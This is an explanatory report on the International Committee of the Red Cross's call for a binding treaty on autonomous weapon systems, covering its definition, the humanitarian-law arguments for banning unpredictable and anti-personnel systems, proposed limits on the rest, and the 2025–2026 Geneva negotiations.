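# The Red Cross position on autonomous weapons: two bans, limits on the rest, and a binding treaty

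## What the ICRC means by an autonomous weapon and how it came to ask for a treaty

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to adopt new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapon systems (AWS). These are weapons that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC (2021) wanted states to ban AWS whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and AWS that target people. For all other AWS, it proposed requiring human supervision and limiting the types of target, the situations of use, and the duration, area and scale of use.

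The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation that has worked in armed conflicts for some 160 years. Only states can make law, and they are free to disagree with the ICRC about weapons. But through the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and other treaties, they gave it a mandate to protect and assist people caught up in war. It also works to promote and develop international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part. It played a significant role in making many of the rules on weapons, according to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025. It raises concerns about weapons based on their actual or foreseeable effects on civilians and combatants. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated their joint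 call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

### One strike, step by step

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the fullest version of the ICRC's definition. Suppose an armed force uses an autonomous weapon against enemy armoured vehicles. A person activates or launches the weapon, which then needs no further human action. Its sensors measure something physical, such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. Software, or a fuse in a simpler weapon, compares the reading with a target profile, which is a generalised set of readings that represents a type of target. The profile for an armoured vehicle might combine a certain outline, infrared signature and speed. If the reading fits, the weapon fires without anyone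 looking at the vehicle first.

A match with the profile triggers the strike, and the profile is only a proxy for what the user wants to hit. In an example the ICRC gave in 2021, a car or a bus might fit a profile meant for military jeeps or personnel carriers.

The user of an AWS therefore does not choose, and may not even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. A soldier who aims an anti-tank missile picks a particular tank, but the user of an AWS picks only a kind of object, an area and a period of time. Anything in that area that fits the profile during that time can trigger the weapon. Most of what the ICRC asks for is meant to make up for this missing knowledge or, where the ICRC thinks nothing can, to forbid the weapon.

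### Five test cases

The test is whether a person chooses the specific target, so the weapon's sophistication matters little. An AWS may use artificial intelligence (AI) but does not have to.

A contact mine is an autonomous weapon because, after someone lays it and leaves, it explodes under anything that applies the right pressure. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and says they are the only kind that armies have used with far fewer restraints than the others, with consequences bad enough that states wrote special treaties about them. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons used nearly the same definition but excluded mines.

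A warship's missile defence is an AWS too. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats during an engagement, then checks whether the target is destroyed, without operator input (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). If a sailor supervises the gun and can switch it off, it is still an AWS under the ICRC's definition, but a supervised one. By the time the ICRC published *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), its report of an expert meeting, at least 30 states had defensive weapons of this general type.

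The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, is an even clearer case. It flies over a designated area, compares the signals its sensors pick up with stored radar signatures, and attacks a radar that matches. It is mobile and offensive, and its user knows the least about where the strike will fall. A related munition, the Harop, can operate this way or under remote control, so it can be an AWS in one mode and not in the other.

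A remotely piloted drone is not an AWS, because its operator chooses the target and triggers the strike. This is true even if the drone has an autopilot or a guidance system that locks on to a target a person has already chosen. But many remote-controlled weapons can already identify, track or select targets, and the ICRC warned in 2021 that a software upgrade, or merely a change of military doctrine, could turn them into AWS. Its example was the sentry gun at a border or military base, which selects human targets but, to the ICRC's knowledge, still fires only when an operator authorises it, although manufacturers have offered versions that fire without an operator's approval.

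The definition also excludes software that recommends targets to a commander, because a person must act on the recommendation before any force is used. This is the exclusion that critics attack.

### The software left out

Armies use a great deal of AI that does not fire weapons. Decision-support systems combine satellite images, sensor data, phone signals and social media posts to produce analyses, predictions and recommendations, including about whom or what to strike. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza, as have both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argues that the long diplomatic debate over autonomous weapons has overshadowed these systems. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, likewise found that scholars had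 paid them comparatively little attention. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, made much the same complaint on the ICRC's blog, describing the hasty use of AI to help militaries select and engage targets as the more worrying development.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 paper by Blanchard and Bruun for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two technologies. An autonomous weapon works only at the stage where an attack is carried out, and a false identification can lead straight to a death. Decision-support software works at several stages, from drawing up target lists onwards, and its mistakes kill only if a person acts on them. People do act on them, because users tend to trust a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it (automation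 bias), and a commander can become a passive approver. Blanchard and Bruun concluded that the distinction between the two technologies can blur in practice.

The ICRC addresses these concerns in a separate part of its April 2025 submission, on military decision-making. It warns that someone who attacks solely on the basis of the software's output is serving as a "human rubber stamp". It also warns that an error in one system can spread to others that build on it, and that data from before a war lose their value once the enemy changes tactics. Yet the ICRC also sees uses for the software, such as tracking where civilians are or choosing the munition that will harm fewest of them. It therefore proposes no ban, but insists that a human must make the legal judgement, with the software's output as one source among others.

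The exclusion is consistent with the definition, but it depends on a human actually choosing the targets. An officer who approves recommended targets faster than anyone could check them has barely chosen them, and a treaty confined to AWS would not cover that officer. The critics have found a real gap in what the ICRC's treaty could do, though not a flaw in its reasoning about AWS.

### The rules that the user has to apply

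Five rules of IHL are central to the dispute. The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, or that uses a weapon that cannot be so directed or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires constant care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must call off the attack if it proves not to be. The fifth rule forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*,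 meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

All five bind people, and the ICRC objects to saying that a weapon "decides" anything. It reads each strike by an AWS as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment a person can judge the attack. The user must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks a user can meet this requirement only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

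Sari disputes the timing of verification. States have never agreed whether "selecting" a target includes the operator's choice of a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, or only the system's finding of one particular vehicle. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular vehicle. Nobody can fully meet that duty at activation, when no particular vehicle is in view, so part of the verification falls to the machine. Both sides accept that the user does not know the specific target. The ICRC infers that the user must keep the possibilities few enough to judge beforehand. Sari's reading makes it harder to defend the ICRC's claim that legal assessments may never pass to a machine.

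### From a concern in 2011 to a demand in 2021

The ICRC first publicly raised the subject of autonomous weapons in a 2011 report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts. It asked states to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues before developing and deploying such weapons, but did not ask for new rules.

The ICRC next hosted a meeting in Geneva, from 26 to 28 March 2014, of 21 states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom, and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. The meeting focused on weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. This usefully excluded autonomy in other functions, such as navigation. Kathleen Lawand, who led the ICRC's work on weapons, said that May in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons what role for humans* (2014) that the central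 issue was the possible absence of human control over the critical functions.

According to the ICRC (2014), nobody at the meeting doubted that IHL governs AWS, or that the duty to review whether new weapons are lawful applies to them. Participants broadly agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force, but it was unclear what "meaningful" control would be. They disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Some favoured an explicit ban, and others a new rule that would require and define human control. They also disagreed about accountability. Some feared that no one could be convicted for a war crime caused by an unpredictable weapon, while others replied that a human always decides to deploy it. A few thought states might have a duty to explore the technology if it could spare soldiers and civilians.

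The participants did not all define "autonomous" the same way. The United Kingdom reserved it for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", and no such system existed. A state using that definition could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any of its existing weapons. The American and ICRC definitions both covered weapons already in service.

In much of the 2014 discussion, speakers argued that software could not make the qualitative judgements that distinction and proportionality require, and probably would not be able to for the foreseeable future. That argument weakens as software improves. By 2021 the ICRC had a firmer one. It said the comparison that matters is between people who use weapons against targets they choose and people who use weapons against targets they do not specifically choose, rather than between machines and humans.

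From 2015 the ICRC called on states to set internationally agreed limits, and it held its second expert meeting at Versoix, near Geneva, on 15 and 16 March 2016 to explore where those limits might lie. Twenty states and 14 individual experts reviewed weapons already in service, expecting that the conditions under which armies trusted them would show what use was acceptable. One speaker described a land-based system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian aircraft, its rounds destroy themselves if they miss, it runs for limited periods, and a commander can stop it. There had been no reports of civilian harm from it in 11 years. Israel's Iron Dome, by contrast, intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets but had at times mistaken friendly aircraft for threats, and the American Patriot missile-defence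 system had apparently caused two friendly-fire incidents in 13 engagements during one period of operations.

The ICRC's report of the 2016 meeting records general support for human control but, once more, no agreement on what kind or how much. All three speakers on definitions agreed that no clear line separates an "automated" weapon from an "autonomous" one. Several participants nonetheless found the ICRC's definition too broad a basis for regulation because it included weapons that states regard as lawful. The ICRC replied that it was not proposing to ban everything the definition covered, and that a wide definition made it possible to ask which constraints kept existing weapons lawful. In June 2026 the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons was using a draft description close to the ICRC's, based on the ability to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by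 a human operator.

The participants at Versoix offered three courses of action, which states could combine. The first was to apply existing law better through national legal reviews of new weapons. Critics pointed out that few states conduct such reviews, and that those that do conduct them alone and mostly in secret. The second was a new instrument to regulate or prohibit AWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states had been discussing them since 2014. The third was to work out what human control existing IHL already requires and set limits on AWS accordingly.

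For the next few years the ICRC mostly followed that third course and added ethics to it. Its April 2018 report, *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, dealt with the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity. It concluded that these concerns together could perhaps rule out AWS that target people, and might even limit those that target objects, depending on the danger to human life. The wording was tentative, but it anticipated one of the two later bans, the one on AWS that target people. In June 2020 a joint study with SIPRI, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, examined the practical elements of human control and found that the ethical concerns were greater where AWS target humans or put civilians at incidental risk.

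By mid-2020, the ICRC had told states what general types of limit it had in mind: on predictability, targets, duration and scope of use, situations of use, and human supervision. It had deliberately left open whether these should be new law, policy standards or shared practices, so a government could agree with nearly all of its analysis without accepting any new legal obligation.

In its position of 12 May 2021, the ICRC said it was now "convinced" that the limits should be legally binding rules specific to AWS, and it turned its general types of limit into two prohibitions and a set of restrictions. It said new law would bring legal certainty and stability, and that without it the development and use of AWS might weaken protections that victims of war already have. It said political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria could still help, in addition to the binding rules.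 It left the exact scope of each prohibition for discussion with states.

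## The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons and the limits on the rest

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable, and to restrict the rest so that users can foresee what they will do. It derives both proposals largely from existing law.

### Firing blind

The ICRC pointed out in 2025 that IHL works only through what people decide and do, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. A machine can perform technical tasks such as measuring a heat signature, but a person must judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on.

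IHL is less clear about when the person must judge. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as any violent act against the enemy, offensive or defensive. That leaves open whether an AWS that strikes ten times makes ten attacks or one, and whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or when a target triggers it. The ICRC counts each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation, because that is a person's last chance to judge it. It cites as precedent a 1996 protocol to the CCW on mines, which already applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

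The precedent is the better reason. The other assumes what Sari disputes, that no part of the assessment may pass to the machine.

Because the ICRC counts strikes separately when assessing proportionality, the user of an autonomous weapon cannot normally excuse heavy civilian harm from one strike by pointing to the military value of others. The ICRC makes an exception for strikes that belong together, as when a force launches loitering munitions at several radars to bring down one air-defence system. The user may then weigh each strike in light of the whole operation.

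If users must vouch at activation for every strike that may follow, they need to know what could trigger one. The ICRC expects them to understand how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, how the weapon might fail, and how it would react to tampering or deception. It compares this with guided bombs, which are not autonomous weapons. Someone who drops a guided bomb has to know whether it uses GPS or a laser, because an enemy can defeat GPS guidance with false signals and laser guidance with smoke.

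The ICRC describes a user without this knowledge as "blind firing". Such a user can neither direct the weapon at a military objective nor limit its effects, and IHL already forbids such attacks. Being able to explain the effects also matters because, as the ICRC said in 2021, it is hard to hold anyone to account for an unlawful strike if nobody can say why the weapon struck a particular person or object.

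### Bad weapons and bad uses

IHL has separate rules for weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and for indiscriminate attacks, and the proposed ban draws on both.

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal or expected circumstances of use, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The fault is in the design, and a government's lawyers should find it when they review the weapon. An attack can also be indiscriminate when the weapon itself is lawful. The ICRC gives the example of an AWS built to hit troop carriers that someone activates where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Using the same weapon in an empty desert might be lawful. The ICRC would therefore ban AWS "designed or used" in such a way that their effects are too hard to foresee.

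The ICRC's 2025 paper names machine learning as the most likely source of bad designs. Machine-learning software works out its own rules from data, and people often cannot say what those rules are. This makes the weapon unpredictable wherever anyone uses it, whereas the unpredictability of other AWS comes mostly from their surroundings. A weapon that keeps learning after launch is worse, because what triggers it may change after lawyers have reviewed it and a commander has activated it. The ICRC says that such a change to how a weapon selects or engages targets requires a new legal review, which is hardly possible during an attack.

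Swarms are on the list because many machines reacting to one another can behave in ways that none of them would alone. A commander would know only how likely various outcomes are under the conditions the designers expected. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that this knowledge is enough to direct the weapon or limit its effects.

The case against learning after launch is very strong, but the case against machine learning in general is weaker, since almost any modern system that recognises objects in images learned to do so from data. If that were enough to make a weapon unlawful, the ban would cover most AWS that use AI, including one that had learned to recognise a class of warship and did not change afterwards. The ICRC says only that such weapons are "likely" to be unpredictable, so a treaty would have to specify which ones are.

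### Three objections

The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is aimed at those that give the user no sound basis for estimating what they will hit. No weapon is wholly predictable, since shells scatter and missiles malfunction. The ICRC concedes that some unpredictability is inherent in every autonomous weapon, because the user never knows the specific target. But a gunner knows what the gun is pointing at and roughly how widely the shells will scatter, and can decide whether that is acceptable with a village nearby. For the same reason, the ICRC's point that the user of a swarm knows only probabilities does not disqualify swarms if those probabilities are reliable.

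The word "sufficiently" is a harder problem, because it sets no threshold. In the Geneva talks, according to a United Nations transcript, Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the draft required. The ICRC's 2025 paper says that users must be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which replaces one vague term with another. Its defenders can fairly reply that IHL is full of such terms, including "excessive" in the proportionality rule, which nobody has ever quantified. But vagueness does more damage in a ban on a type of weapon, because each government would decide for itself, probably in secret, whether its own weapon was predictable enough, and a lenient decision would cover every later use of that weapon.

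Engineers are most likely to object that testing can show that a weapon is reliable even if nobody can explain how it works. An armed force could test its software on a hundred thousand vehicles and measure the error rate without knowing what the software responds to. The best reply is that the test results hold only for conditions like those of the test, and an enemy will try to change those conditions. The ICRC observes that hacking, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. A user with no idea what the software responds to cannot tell when the test results have stopped applying.

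This shows that testing is not enough, but not that users need a full account of the mechanism. It might be enough for them to know which features trigger the weapon and in what conditions it fails. In 2021 the ICRC asked that people be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, and in 2025 it extended this to the weapon's "functioning and effects". A thoroughly tested weapon with opaque software might meet the 2021 wording but not the 2025 wording.

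### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose the testing has gone perfectly and the error rates hold in battle. In this example, with numbers invented for this report, a weapon recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. It examines each of the 20 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles in its area once. On average, it will make 19 right matches and 4 wrong ones, so about one match in six is wrong. If there are 2,000 civilian vehicles instead, it will still make 19 right matches but 40 wrong ones, so about two matches in three are wrong.

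The weapon is equally accurate and its results are equally predictable in both places, but in the busier place the user can predict that most strikes will hit civilian vehicles. Under the ICRC's reading, even the quieter place is a problem, because the user has good reason to expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon. Whether or not four wrong matches are acceptable, a commander cannot judge whether an attack is lawful from the manufacturer's accuracy figure alone, and also needs to know what else is in the area.

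This is why the ICRC wants limits on how people use predictable AWS as well as a ban on unpredictable ones.

### What each limit is for

The limit on targets would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, military radars and incoming missiles. Other objects become military objectives only because of their location, use or intended purpose, like a hotel that houses troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. In every case, destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage at the time.

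A tank that is a military objective when the weapon is activated will almost certainly still be one an hour later. A civilian truck requisitioned by an army is a military objective only while it carries soldiers to the front. If it has dropped them off by the time the weapon finds it, the strike is unlawful, even if the sensors worked perfectly. Trucks are also hard to tell apart. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one that targets utility trucks used by enemy soldiers, which might hit the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians. Better sensors might help distinguish between vehicles, but the user still cannot know at activation what a truck will be doing later.

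Limits on duration and area keep the user's knowledge from going out of date. If 200 civilian vehicles drive through the area in the illustration every hour, ten hours of operation turn the quieter case into the busier one. A larger area contains more that the user has to know about and makes the weapon harder to supervise.

A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage from a bad judgement. If the weapon in the illustration could fire only five times, at a random selection of its matches, it would on average hit fewer than one civilian vehicle in the quieter place and more than three in the busier one. The odds of any one strike hitting a civilian vehicle would stay the same. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions set a precedent by exempting certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each submunition is designed to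 detect and engage a single target object.

The ICRC would also restrict AWS to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This would prevent the weapons from mistaking them for targets and protect people near a real target. The ICRC's examples are the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, a fenced military compound, and an air exclusion zone. This limit is the strictest and would rule out nearly all use in towns, but it follows from the ICRC's view of proportionality. A user who does not know where a strike will fall can hardly weigh the harm to people nearby, or the wider harm if the strike cuts off a city's water or power.

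Finally, a person should supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. Those responsible cannot meet their duty to call off an unlawful attack if they cannot see what is happening or reach the weapon. The ICRC does not accept that an AWS is too fast for anyone to intervene. If another available weapon would allow a person to intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use that weapon instead.

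The ICRC proposes no numerical limits, such as a maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. It wants a combination of limits, and a short operation over open sea needs fewer of them than a long one over land.

### The military price

These limits would remove some of the advantages that make armies want AWS. The ICRC listed the main ones in 2021. AWS can react faster than people, and they can close off an area without soldiers to guard it. They can attack in greater numbers because nobody has to control each one, and they can keep operating when the enemy jams communications.

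The last of these, the duty of supervision, is the most awkward for the ICRC. Jamming can leave a remotely controlled drone useless, because its operator can no longer trigger a strike. An AWS can keep operating, but its supervisor can no longer watch or stop it. A strict duty of supervision would therefore forbid AWS in the conditions where they are most useful.

In its 2025 paper, the ICRC asks for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible". Where supervision is not feasible, it would accept an effective mechanism for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. It also calls for a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. A force could therefore probably still send a loitering munition against radars through heavy jamming, if the area were small, the flight short and no civilians present. This compromise is sensible, but it gives up a good deal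 of protection. Self-destruction limits how long a weapon can keep making mistakes, but it does not protect a bus that comes into view while the weapon is still active.

The ICRC cites current practice as evidence that the limits are workable. In its 2025 account, armies generally use AWS only against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. This shows that armies can follow the limits when defending a ship or a base. It is weaker evidence about offensive weapons, and the ICRC itself reports that armies and manufacturers are moving towards wider use and more kinds of target. For many governments, the main drawback is that the limits would restrict weapons they do not yet have. The limits would also largely prevent an army from using AWS against an enemy that moves its troops in ordinary pickup trucks, while that enemy could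 still use AWS against the army's tanks.

### What survived in Geneva

The states negotiating in Geneva were already familiar with the idea of such limits. They work through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body under the CCW that decides by consensus. In 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

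The December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), went further. It would prohibit the use of LAWS if users could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". This is close to the ICRC's ban, though it does not mention explaining the effects. The draft also said that states "should" limit target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, make deactivation or self-destruction possible, and prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. It would have confined LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC treats that phrase as equivalent to military objectives by nature, but the phrase is looser, and a government could argue that it covers a requisitioned truck.

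Some observers at an online consultation in January 2026 complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). There was also concern that the word "significantly" would let a weapon alter its mission slightly.

By July the draft had regained the missing language but no longer restricted targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), submitted in August, defended paragraph 32, which prohibited effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, and paragraph 39(c), which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, but said that removing the restriction on targets significantly undermined it. It gave the example of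 a bus that carries soldiers for a time but is carrying only civilians again when the weapon strikes. To restore the restriction, it proposed a new paragraph, 36(b) bis: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives ..."

Predictability was one of several points still in dispute in the last days. Delegations also disagreed about the description of LAWS, the human role, and the chair's removal of a paragraph against making or acquiring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September meeting, records the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, acknowledging that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of IHL. The chair had added explanations of these terms. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Peru defended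 the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three.

The report that the GGE adopted by consensus the next day, 4 September, no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The advocacy group blamed Russia, the United States and other states for weakening provisions that had wide support.

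Part of the idea remained. A week later, in den Bosch presented the report in a meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said that its measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit seems to have survived too. Peru still counted it among the draft's achievements on 3 September, and Human Rights Watch found restrictions in the final text on systems that cannot comply with IHL. But that prohibition only applies existing law to AWS, whereas the four deleted terms would have specified what governments should look for in a weapon before using it.

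Türkiye put on record before the report was adopted that its references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. In the same meeting, the chair explained that the report's description of LAWS covers a weapon that finds its own targets within a class, such as a type of vehicle. The chair distinguished this from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. This seems to mean that a weapon sent against one chosen column of vehicles could fall outside the rules even if it selected the individual vehicles itself.

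States do not appear to have restored the restriction to military objectives by nature, since the chair's summary of the report's main elements does not mention it. The ICRC's paragraph would have barred armies from using an autonomous weapon against trucks that the enemy had borrowed from civilians. Without that paragraph, the lawfulness of such an attack depends on the general rules of international humanitarian law and on the commander's guess about who will be in the trucks when the weapon finds them.

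## The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to ban anti-personnel AWS, meaning those designed or used to apply force directly to people, rather than only limit their use. Its legal argument concerns the mistakes such weapons would make. A soldier can gain legal protection in seconds by being wounded or surrendering, while a truck might take an afternoon to lose its military role. The ICRC also makes an ethical argument, which would apply even if the weapons made no mistakes.

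### Who may be attacked

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection once they are *hors de combat*. Both changes depend on conduct, intentions and context. The ICRC's 2025 paper gives examples in which a sensor might not detect the legally relevant facts.

The sensor readings of a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look like those of a soldier getting ready to shoulder a rifle and fire. States also haven't agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it only as a wish to negotiate.

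A wounded soldier might lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards enemy lines to surrender and get medical help. Nobody may attack the soldier in any of these cases, but moving towards enemy lines can look a lot like an advance.

A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses protection for as long as that lasts. The difference is the thief's intention, which no sensor measures. Additional Protocol I requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt.

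The theft is the weakest of these cases against machines in particular, because a human guard cannot see intentions either. The guard can shout a challenge, but a cautious weapon could hold its fire. Surrender and wounds are harder to account for in a weapon's programming. Designers might limit a weapon to people who are upright, armed and approaching, but a soldier on the way to surrender may be all three. If they also made it spare anyone who lies down, it would be of little use against infantry, who lie down when they come under fire.

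In a 2021 paper, the ICRC argued that people surrender and react to wounds in too many ways for a target profile to cover, and that a person's status can change after the commander has activated the weapon. A machine that recognised surrender as well as an experienced soldier does would largely answer both points. The ICRC would still object, because it holds that only a person may make the legal judgement, and no person is looking when the weapon fires. If Sari is right that a machine can do part of the verification, the legal case for a ban depends on how good the software is.

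Surrender and wounds are also why the ICRC wants a ban here rather than limits. Keeping AWS away from civilians would address the case of the thief. But any place with enemy soldiers may contain some who are wounded or want to surrender, and the attack itself wounds more of them and makes more want to surrender.

### A risk of violations

The law allows shelling even though a shell, like an autonomous weapon system (AWS), cannot recognise surrender. Additional Protocol I protects people whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. A gunner who could not have known about a white flag ten kilometres away has not broken that rule. An army might make the same argument for an AWS, and the comparison is fair if the weapon searches for two minutes over a trench that an observer has just checked. It is much less convincing for a munition that circles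 for an hour and then dives at one person. A soldier that close would have seen the person's raised hands, and the army removed that check by sending the weapon instead.

In 2021 and again in 2025, the ICRC concluded that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which anti-personnel AWS would not pose a "significant risk" of violations. It does not say that every use of them is already unlawful, though it came close in 2021, when it found it difficult to envisage how anyone could use them lawfully. IHL tolerates a good deal of risk, so to ban the whole class of weapon because of this risk, states would have to believe that the lawful uses are too rare, or too hard to separate from the others, to be worth keeping. In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC accordingly presents its proposed prohibitions and restrictions as going beyond existing IHL where necessary.

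### No survivors

IHL also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The ICRC argues that an anti-personnel AWS may violate this rule if it cannot recognise and spare people who clearly surrender, or who are defenceless because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. This would depend on the circumstances, and the ICRC is most concerned about swarms and other large-scale use.

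A hypothetical example shows why scale matters. A swarm attacks 30 soldiers in the open, using the heat and outline of a human body as its target profile. The first ten munitions kill four soldiers and wound six. If the next munition picks at random among the 26 survivors, it has almost a one in four chance of hitting someone who is already wounded, and that chance tends to grow as the attack goes on. Wounded soldiers and those who throw away their rifles still match the profile, so with enough munitions the swarm would kill everyone.

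A commander who launches a single munition could reasonably answer that nobody ordered that quarter be denied and that the enemy could have surrendered before the launch. That defence is weak if the commander knows how the weapon works and launches enough of them to hit everybody. The claim about quarter therefore covers fewer cases than the claim about risk, but it is more serious because in those cases the weapons would be working as designed.

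### Death by algorithm

The ethical argument starts from the premise that people have moral agency and machines, however sophisticated, do not. The ICRC (2021) argues that a decision to kill is morally responsible only if a person has really deliberated about it, and that without such deliberation nobody has recognised the dignity of those who may die. It uses the term "death by algorithm" for killing by a weapon that fires when a target matches a profile. Such a weapon treats a human life as sensor data and removes the chance that a soldier will decide not to shoot even when the law would allow it.

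A critic could object that this wrongs a soldier no more than death by shell does, because the gunner never sees the people in the target area and cannot spare any of them once the shell is in the air. A defender of the ban can reply that someone at least judged that the people in that place should come under fire at that time. With an AWS, someone judged only that people of a certain description should die if they turn up. The difference is real when the weapon searches a wide area for hours. It almost disappears when an officer releases the weapon over a trench where a known platoon is sheltering, because the officer has then thought about the victims as much as the gunner did.

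The argument from dignity is also harder to defend if AWS kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do. Soldiers kill out of fear and revenge, and a civilian who had to choose might prefer to face the machine. The ICRC answers that this choice would not arise, because AWS make it harder for people to anticipate and limit the effects of their attacks. If that prediction proved wrong, the ICRC would have to argue that death without deliberation is bad enough to outweigh the additional wrongful deaths from using soldiers, and its 2021 paper gives no way of weighing the two.

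The argument from restraint is stronger. Feelings can make people more cruel as well as more merciful, but the law already forbids most of the harm that cruelty adds, such as shooting prisoners. Only another person's restraint, however, can save a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill. An AWS removes that possibility for as long as it operates, while a shell removes it only for the seconds of its flight.

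The ICRC's legal and ethical arguments fit together awkwardly. Its legal analysis insists that a human always makes the decision to attack and remains accountable, while its ethical analysis says that AWS in effect replace human decisions about life and death with machine processes. Both can be true if a person decides on the attack, and someone is therefore responsible for the deaths, but nobody decides that a particular soldier should die. Artillery attacks often involve no decision about particular soldiers either.

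### The crew inside the tank

A weapon aimed at a tank kills its crew, and a weapon aimed at a warship may kill hundreds of sailors, yet the ban would cover neither. If the wrong is killing without deliberation, a tank crew is wronged as much as an infantry soldier. The ICRC partly concedes this. It said in 2021 that its ethical concerns apply to all autonomous weapons that endanger people and are "most acute" for those that target people directly. It contrasted these with weapons used against unmanned objects such as missiles, which avoids the harder case of crewed targets. A footnote quotes its joint study with SIPRI, which accepted that the same concerns could arise over inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings.

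The legal argument better supports the line between people and objects. A tank's legal status is stable, but a soldier on foot may no longer be a lawful target by the time the weapon arrives. A tank crew can also surrender, and a weapon that homes in on the tank's outline may not detect the surrender, but this should happen less often than soldiers being wounded in the open. The line therefore makes sense as a way of reducing unlawful strikes, but much less sense as a statement about which deaths are undignified.

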